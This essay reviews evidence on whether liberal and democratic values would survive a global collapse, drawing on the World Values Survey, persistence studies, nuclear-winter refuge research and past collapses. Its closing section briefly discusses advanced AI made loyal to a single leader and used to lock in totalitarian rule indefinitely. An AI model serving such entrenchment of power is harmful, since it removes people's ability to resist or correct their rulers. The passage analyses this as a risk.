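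They argue that industrialization mainly weakens religious authority, and that the demand for personal freedom grows later, when most people work in services and with information. This fits the twentieth century better than a simple link between industry and freedom, because it allows for industrial dictatorships.

Their evidence comes mostly from the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in dozens of countries similar questions, such as whether homosexuality can ever be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and whether they have signed a petition. People in rich countries give far more of the answers that indicate self-expression values. This difference could have many causes, so differences between generations are more informative. In a 1970 survey of six West European countries, among older people, those who put order and stable prices first vastly outnumbered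 those who put free speech and a say in government first. Among the youngest adults, who had grown up in the postwar boom, the two groups were about equal in size. Later surveys found that this generation largely kept its priorities as it aged.

If people form their values when young, a rebuilt society's values would lag behind its technology. If survivors restored industry within fifty years, their leaders would have grown up hungry. Values might then regress only temporarily, with liberal values arriving a generation or two after the recovery. Commenting on OscarD's 2026 post about values after a collapse, Denkenberger warned that this delay could be long enough for global totalitarianism to become permanent, or for worse values to shape advanced AI and be locked in through it.

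The surveys also give some support to MacAskill. In a 2000 paper comparing 65 societies, Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that historically Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian and communist countries kept distinctive values even after allowing for differences in wealth. Development seemed to move them in a similar direction from different starting points. A rebuilt society might likewise become more tolerant but remain much less tolerant than present-day Sweden.

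### Recognizing moral truths

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues instead that societies become more liberal because liberal values are correct and people gradually recognize this. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he defines liberalism as recognizing people's moral equality, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. He points out that over the last few centuries opinion has become more liberal in many countries and on many separate issues, including slavery, torture, conquest and votes for women. He argues that random drift would not produce such a consistent direction and that biological evolution is too slow to have caused it. Huemer concludes that some people recognize moral truths despite the prejudices of their time, press for reform and persuade others.

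Huemer was defending moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If he is right, the people of a rebuilt civilization would have the same moral truths to discover, but they might take a long time to do so. If slavery was always wrong, people, including some great philosophers, failed to act on that fact for thousands of years.

Wealth might explain the delay. Wiblin suggested to Morris that fossil fuels gave people time to think about morality and made it easier to do what they thought right. Morris replied that this was compatible with his theory, because energy would still be the ultimate cause. He admitted that nobody yet has a good way of testing whether reflection or competition did more to make values liberal. The answer may not matter much for recovery after a collapse, since both explanations imply that a rich society would become liberal.

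### One trend or many?

The main weakness of all these theories is that countries did not become liberal independently of one another. By Morris's own account, the change began around the North Atlantic, and other countries imitated Britain because it was rich and powerful. Britain also pressed other governments to give up slavery, and after 1945 the United States and its allies oversaw new democratic constitutions in Japan and West Germany. Even a hundred such countries may therefore provide little more evidence for the theories than one would.

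In his book, Morris recalls hiring local women to carry water and cook when he was a graduate student in Kenya. He took this as a sign that he had entered a farming society with farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, in which poor countries supply rich ones. If so, the two countries are not separate tests of how energy sources affect values, and we have only one independent case of industrialization, compared with several of farming.

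South Korea and Taiwan are perhaps the best cases for convergence. Both grew rich under authoritarian governments and became democracies in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely through domestic pressure. But both also depended on the United States for their defense. The defeats of Nazism and Soviet communism, which Morris describes as rival theories of how to run a high-energy society, are similarly ambiguous. The Soviet economy's long decline is some evidence that central control works badly. Germany's defeat is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union did much of the fighting on the winning side.

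### Does wealth make countries democratic?

Rich countries are more likely to be democracies, but something in their past might have made them both rich and democratic. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested this in *Income and Democracy* (2008). They estimated an equation of this form:

*d*(*i*,*t*) = α *d*(*i*,*t*−1) + γ *y*(*i*,*t*−1) + μ(*t*) + δ(*i*) + error

Here *d* is how democratic country *i* is in period *t*, and *y* is the logarithm of its income per person. The term μ(*t*) covers whatever affects every country in that period, and δ(*i*) covers whatever is permanently different about the country, such as its geography or colonial history. γ measures the effect of earlier income on democracy. The economists found that γ was clearly positive when they left out δ(*i*), but the effect disappeared when they included it. Between 1960 and 2000, countries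 whose incomes grew faster than average did not become more democratic than average.

This is strong evidence against a quick, automatic link but weaker evidence against a slow one, since forty years is barely more than a generation and Inglehart and Welzel expect values to change as generations replace one another. The term μ(*t*) also removes any trend common to all countries, so the test would not detect modernization that affected the whole world at once. The same economists did find that, over the past 500 years, countries that grew richer also became more democratic. They attributed this to early differences in institutions and history that set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. That explanation fits MacAskill's view, because countries might start on different paths after a collapse.

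### Would democracies rebuild fastest?

Democracy may help economies grow, even if wealth does not make countries democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that economies grow faster in the long run under inclusive institutions, which spread political power and protect ordinary people's property. OscarD applies this argument to scattered communities of survivors. Even if most were dictatorships, that would matter little as long as the few that reindustrialized first and spread across the world were democracies.

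The argument requires at least one democracy to exist when the race begins. OscarD, with help from the AI model Claude, listed 74 major civilizations and scored each for how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD then checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD considers this weak evidence, but expects at least one society to develop some democratic features if there are more than a few dozen independent ones.

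A rough calculation supports this. If each society independently had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming a democracy, at least one of 30 societies would do so about 81 percent of the time. The true chance could easily be higher or lower, because many of the 74 societies had contact with one another and the scores involve a good deal of judgment. None of the four democracies was industrial, so the tally cannot be used to test OscarD's view that democracy might have emerged with industrialization even without an ancient precedent. A democratic origin also does not guarantee the other liberal values; Athens, for example, kept slaves.

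The first industrial revolution only partly supports the growth argument. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* observes that the great gains in health, wealth and morals came only after free speech, secure property and the rule of law had spread. Britain had a parliament and comparatively secure property. But Morris estimates that only a quarter to a third of its men could vote, and Britain was running a profitable slave empire at the time. A society could be the first to reindustrialize with institutions inclusive enough for merchants and manufacturers and still deny freedom to many of the people it ruled.

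### How unusual is today's level of democracy?

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) treats today's level of democracy as unusually high. It is high compared with the early nineteenth century, but it has been falling. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26 percent of the world's people lived in democracies at the end of 2025, down from 50 percent in 2005. The share living in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the executive and protect civil liberties, fell from 17 percent to 7 percent.

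These shares depend heavily on a few large countries. Nord and colleagues classify India as an autocracy, and counting it as a democracy would raise the democratic share to about 44 percent. Their averages for the level of liberal democracy depend less on where they draw the line between democracy and autocracy. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30 percent since its peak in 2003 and is back to where it was in 1978. If every country counts equally, it has fallen only 10 percent since its peak in 2012.

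The average level of democracy, weighted by the size of each country's economy, has fallen by more than 36 percent since 2000, to its lowest point in over fifty years. This is the figure hardest to reconcile with theories of convergence. The world became much richer over the same period, but a growing share of its output came from China, which stayed authoritarian, and democracy has recently weakened in the United States.

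The decline in democracy also leaves MacAskill with a smaller loss to explain. By V-Dem's count, three quarters of people now live under autocracy, even with today's technology. A rebuilt civilization in which one person in four lived in a democracy would, by that measure, be as democratic as the world is now.

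## The view that survivors would carry their values through a collapse

Someone can accept that abolition depended on luck and still expect a rebuilt civilization to reject slavery. Survivors who remembered elections and equal rights would raise the first children born after the collapse, with help from whatever schools and churches remained, so nobody would have to rediscover the case against slavery.

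David Manheim, commenting on Aldred's question in 2022, suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 percent of people died, and might even keep improving, though later and more slowly. He also warned that a collapse might damage some norms beyond repair. His threshold would leave a little over 80 million of today's people alive. He did not explain the threshold, and the number of survivors probably matters less than how they live. Eighty million people could keep universities running if they lived in a few connected regions, but they might struggle to teach their children to read if they lived in scattered villages.

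In the same discussion, Jack_S described a reading group's version of the opposing argument, that a true collapse would wipe out education and literacy and return people to preindustrial or even preagricultural norms, so history would in effect restart from an early point. The group had also heard the case for continuity, that if some ethical knowledge survives in all but the most extreme collapses, the survivors would start far ahead of the people of 1000 BC, and their descendants might end up with better values than today's.

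Which argument applies depends partly on how long the recovery takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation keeps a fixed share *r* of its parents' pre-collapse values. After *n* generations, the share left is *r*ⁿ. With 25-year generations, the results are as follows.

| Time to recover | Generations | Share left if *r* = 0.98 | Share left if *r* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2 | 96% | 81% |
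| 200 years | 8 | 85% | 43% |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 45% | 1.5% |

After fifty years, most of the inheritance remains at either rate. After a thousand years, a small difference in *r* determines whether nearly half of it remains or almost none. OscarD reaches a similar judgment without calculating rates. He expects fairly strong memories of democracy in places like Australia and New Zealand if reindustrialization takes tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not if it takes thousands.

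Books could slow the loss, because a reader can learn from an author who died centuries earlier. The endnotes to What We Owe The Future describe how China's Qin dynasty burned books and executed scholars in the third century BC. Confucians still gained many high offices under Emperor Xuan in the first century BC, and Confucianism later became the philosophy of Chinese government. Modern historians think the Qin purge was less thorough than the traditional account claims, so teachers survived as well as texts, and the revival did not depend on books alone.

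The books that survived would not necessarily promote liberal values, either. According to estimates in the same endnotes, printers have produced five to seven billion Bibles, and Mao Zedong's *Little Red Book* has sold 800 to 900 million copies. Survivors would find arguments for equality alongside arguments for many other values. OscarD suggests stocking libraries built to withstand a catastrophe with selected moral literature, which might help if survivors wanted to read it.

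### How long do values last?

In persistence studies, economists test whether places or peoples that had different experiences centuries ago still differ today, including in their attitudes. MacAskill discussed some striking claims from this research in a draft of his book, such as those about lasting harm from the slave trade. After critics attacked the methods, he commissioned a review, which left him too unsure of the findings to include them.

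In his review *Persistence* (2023), Jaime Sevilla reanalyzed seven prominent papers on the long-term effects of historical events. He checked each for three things: a correlation too strong to be chance, a natural experiment showing that the past event caused the present difference, and the same pattern among the children of immigrants. The last test matters because these children may inherit their parents' attitudes but live under another country's institutions. No paper passed all three tests without some doubt, but Sevilla concluded that together they gave moderate evidence that long-term effects exist. Pooling their results, he roughly estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in historical experience causes a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations today.

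Two of the papers gave him reasonable evidence that families pass attitudes on. One found that Africans whose ancestors came from areas heavily raided by slave traders are less trusting, even after allowing for the history of the place where they now live. The other found that children of immigrants in Europe are more individualistic if their parents came from countries that spent longer under the Western Church. A third paper linked ancestral use of the plow to fewer women in paid work, but the effect did not appear reliably among immigrants' children, which suggests that something outside the family maintains it. A collapse that destroyed institutions might end differences like this one but leave those passed down in families.

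Sevilla could not tell whether or how fast these effects fade with time, so *r* in the table above is unknown. One of the seven papers found that German towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s. Yet medieval violence was only very weakly related to anti-Jewish riots in the early nineteenth century, which is odd if families had been passing down the same hatred all along.

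Later work has cast more doubt on the methods. Neighboring places resemble each other in income, religion and other traits, so a hundred towns may contain only as much information as a handful of independent ones. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics, each tending to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test that ignored geography found a strong link between the two in 38 percent of the simulations, instead of the expected 5 percent or so. They then reran a leading result from each of 30 published studies, correcting for this problem. Only two stayed significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at 10 percent.

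Conley and Kelly stress that a real effect can lose its statistical significance because the data are too poor to settle the matter. Hans-Joachim Voth, a coauthor of the study of German towns, argues in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* that persistence is real and that several of the criticisms are mistaken. He wants researchers to study when persistence breaks down. That would be the most useful research for predicting the effects of a collapse, since the existing studies mostly follow societies that were never cut off from their past so completely.

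Even if the persistence studies are right, they only partly support Manheim, because survivors would pass on what the collapse had taught them as well as what they had believed before it. If mistrust caused by the slave trade has lasted for generations, mistrust caused by a global catastrophe could last too.

### Who would survive?

The values that survivors pass on also depend on who survives. MacAskill and Beckstead worry that a catastrophe might hit democracies hardest, and a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would devastate North America and Europe. OscarD replies that China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa would suffer about as badly. The places likely to fare best in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic.

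OscarD drew up this list partly by asking AI models, but some of it has better evidence. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* (2022), Boyd and Wilson took the food production of 38 island nations and reduced it by the crop losses that climate modelers predict for different amounts of soot. They ruled out any island left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. In the worst case, with 150 million tons of soot, Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu still had enough food, and Australia could have fed another 85 million people. In the same scenario, food production fell by 97 percent or more in the United States, Russia, China and France, so the major autocracies would fare no better than the major democracies.

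Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 factors, such as energy supply, manufacturing and political stability, and looked at New Zealand in detail. Australia ranked first and New Zealand second. Peer review later changed some of their figures but not the main conclusions. The worst case is also disputed. One estimate they cite is that a war between the United States and Russia would produce about 30 million tons of soot.

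Boyd and Wilson's case study is much less reassuring than the food figures. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only refinery, moves its food almost entirely by road and cannot make many of the spare parts its machines need. If trade stopped for long, they think the country could fall back to an eighteenth-century agricultural economy. New Zealanders might then keep their parliament for a while, but they might not be among the first to rebuild industry.

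OscarD's reply is also weaker if many people survive outside the five islands, which have roughly 35 million people. If only 80 million people survived worldwide, the islanders could be over 40 percent of humanity. If a billion survived, they would be about 3.5 percent, unless they took in many refugees. The rebuilt world's values would then depend much more on what people believed in the rest of the Southern Hemisphere and the tropics. OscarD can answer that only the societies that reindustrialize and expand matter in the end, but this answer works only if the islands keep enough industry to lead.

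The type of catastrophe also matters. In a pandemic, the ability to close borders is crucial and distance from nuclear targets is irrelevant. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on where people would best withstand global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) report that island nations had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during COVID-19, compared with 194 elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest as refuges from a severe pandemic. Scandinavia, Canada and Switzerland would be hit hard by a nuclear winter, but they also look strong in a pandemic because of their health systems. Disease would also leave buildings and libraries standing, so more of the old culture might survive for the same number of deaths.

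If instead something destroyed electricity grids and industry worldwide, the farmers least affected would be those who use little fertilizer and machinery. Jehn and colleagues name Switzerland, Uruguay, Australia and New Zealand as good places to be in that case. But when they drop the requirement of stable democracy, China and Brazil also meet many of their criteria, and they note that Cuba has coped with shortages of fuel and fertilizer before. OscarD's claim about democratic survivors is thus stronger for nuclear winters and pandemics than for a worldwide industrial failure.

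The same review suggests that democracy helps societies survive. During COVID-19, more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. In the cold decades after 536, when volcanic eruptions dimmed the sun, societies with broader political participation tended to do better. If this pattern held in a larger catastrophe, the survivors would be more democratic than the people who died.

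This evidence has limits. Jehn and colleagues counted a factor if even one document linked it to resilience, and they warn that a small group of researchers has produced much of the work on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd is a coauthor of both the island study and the review, so the two are not independent. Jehn and colleagues also observe that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises, so a country that was a democracy before a catastrophe might not be one afterward.

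### Trust after war and disaster

MacAskill expects survivors to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less morally open-minded. The best evidence on cooperation comes from war. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and five coauthors reviewed nearly 20 studies covering more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence were typically more active in their communities afterward and more generous in behavioral experiments. On this evidence, MacAskill is probably wrong about cooperation among neighbors.

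He may still be right about impartiality. Bauer and his coauthors found some signs that the extra generosity goes mainly to people's own group. In one of the experiments, with children in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone, those most affected by war shared more equally with their own community, but not with outsiders. People living in close-knit communities that distrust one another could cooperate in daily life and still be intolerant.

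These studies usually compare people who suffered more with people who suffered less in the same country, so they would miss a fall in trust that affected everyone. The wars they cover also ended with most of the world intact and able to trade or send aid. After a global collapse, there might be no outside help, and communities might compete for food for years. OscarD thinks that ruthless people could do well at first by looting, but that cooperative groups would probably survive better over several years. This is a reasonable guess, though groups can also cooperate to rob their neighbors.

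The evidence on open-mindedness is more favorable to MacAskill. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 countries for *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011). They called a culture "tight" if it had strong norms and little tolerance for people who broke them. Countries with more past conflict, disease, natural disaster and scarcity tended to be tighter, and tight countries tended to have more autocratic governments and less open media. Gelfand's explanation is that people facing a common danger need to coordinate, and strict rules help them do it.

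If threat makes cultures tighter, a global collapse should do so almost everywhere. But the evidence is a correlation across only 33 countries, many of them neighbors with a shared history, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the persistence studies. There are also large exceptions. Ukraine suffered famine and enormous wartime losses in the twentieth century, yet it had the loosest culture of the 33. The survey took place about a decade after the Soviet Union broke up, and the loss of an old authority may loosen norms even as danger tightens them. A collapse would bring both danger and a loss of authority.

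### What followed past collapses

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher and a coauthor of the 2026 resilience review, is more positive about the political effects of past collapses. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp argues that most early states and empires, which he calls Goliaths, depended on domination, and that growing inequality made them fragile. When they fell, their elites lost much, but many ordinary people escaped taxes and forced labor and sometimes became healthier. People in much of the former Roman Empire, for example, grew taller.

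This is evidence against the idea that collapse always makes societies more oppressive. Yet most of the states Kemp describes had few liberal values to lose, so their subjects could gain freedom simply because a tyrant had gone. People in a modern democracy would lose the courts and elections that protect them. Kemp expects a future collapse to be far worse than earlier ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people depend on global supply chains instead of growing their own food.

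Past collapses are also mixed evidence on whether a culture can pass on what it knows. After the western Roman Empire fell, the Church preserved Latin and many books. Slavery also survived, as did parts of Roman law. In Greece, the fall of the Mycenaean palaces around 1200 BC ended the use of writing for some four centuries. Only a small number of palace scribes had known the script. A modern society would be much less likely to lose writing, because most adults can read. But both collapses were regional, so people could relearn lost skills from neighbors, as the Greeks did when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Survivors of a global collapse could do this only if some society had kept the knowledge.

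### Would a catastrophe serve as a warning?

Survivors might also learn from the disaster and become more careful with dangerous technology. In a note to his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill says this benefit is real but limited. He thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and is in some ways worse prepared, because pandemics have become a partisan issue and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees that the effect is probably small and adds that it could be negative, since countries might become more suspicious of each other after a catastrophe.

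COVID-19 is a weak test of how people would respond to the death of billions, because it killed fewer than one person in 200 and most survivors returned to their old lives. The Second World War killed a far larger share of humanity, and governments responded by founding the United Nations and adopting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That response was liberal partly because of who had won the war, and it did not prevent a nuclear arms race. So a large enough catastrophe can lead to reform, but the kind of reform depends on who holds power afterward.

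### When a temporary loss becomes permanent

Even if values eventually recovered, they might be worse for decades first. In response to OscarD, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, objected that global totalitarianism or advanced AI could make such a loss permanent. Past dictatorships have often ended because foreign powers defeated them or because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A global dictatorship would have no foreign enemies, though it would still need people to carry out its orders.

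Advanced AI might remove that need. MacAskill warns that developers could make AI systems loyal to a single leader, and that these systems could enforce laws or commitments indefinitely. This makes Denkenberger's concern about AI more serious. A society that had regained today's technology could already build advanced AI. If people's values recover a generation later than their industry, as the work on security and self-expression suggests, people would be making decisions about AI before their values had recovered.

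Denkenberger gave no probabilities, and there are reasons to doubt that the danger is large. Scattered communities would be hard for one government to conquer, at least at first, and people could build AI with bad values without any collapse. So we should compare the people who would build it after a recovery with those building it now. If the later builders were less liberal, a collapse could do permanent harm even if Manheim is right that most values would otherwise have survived.
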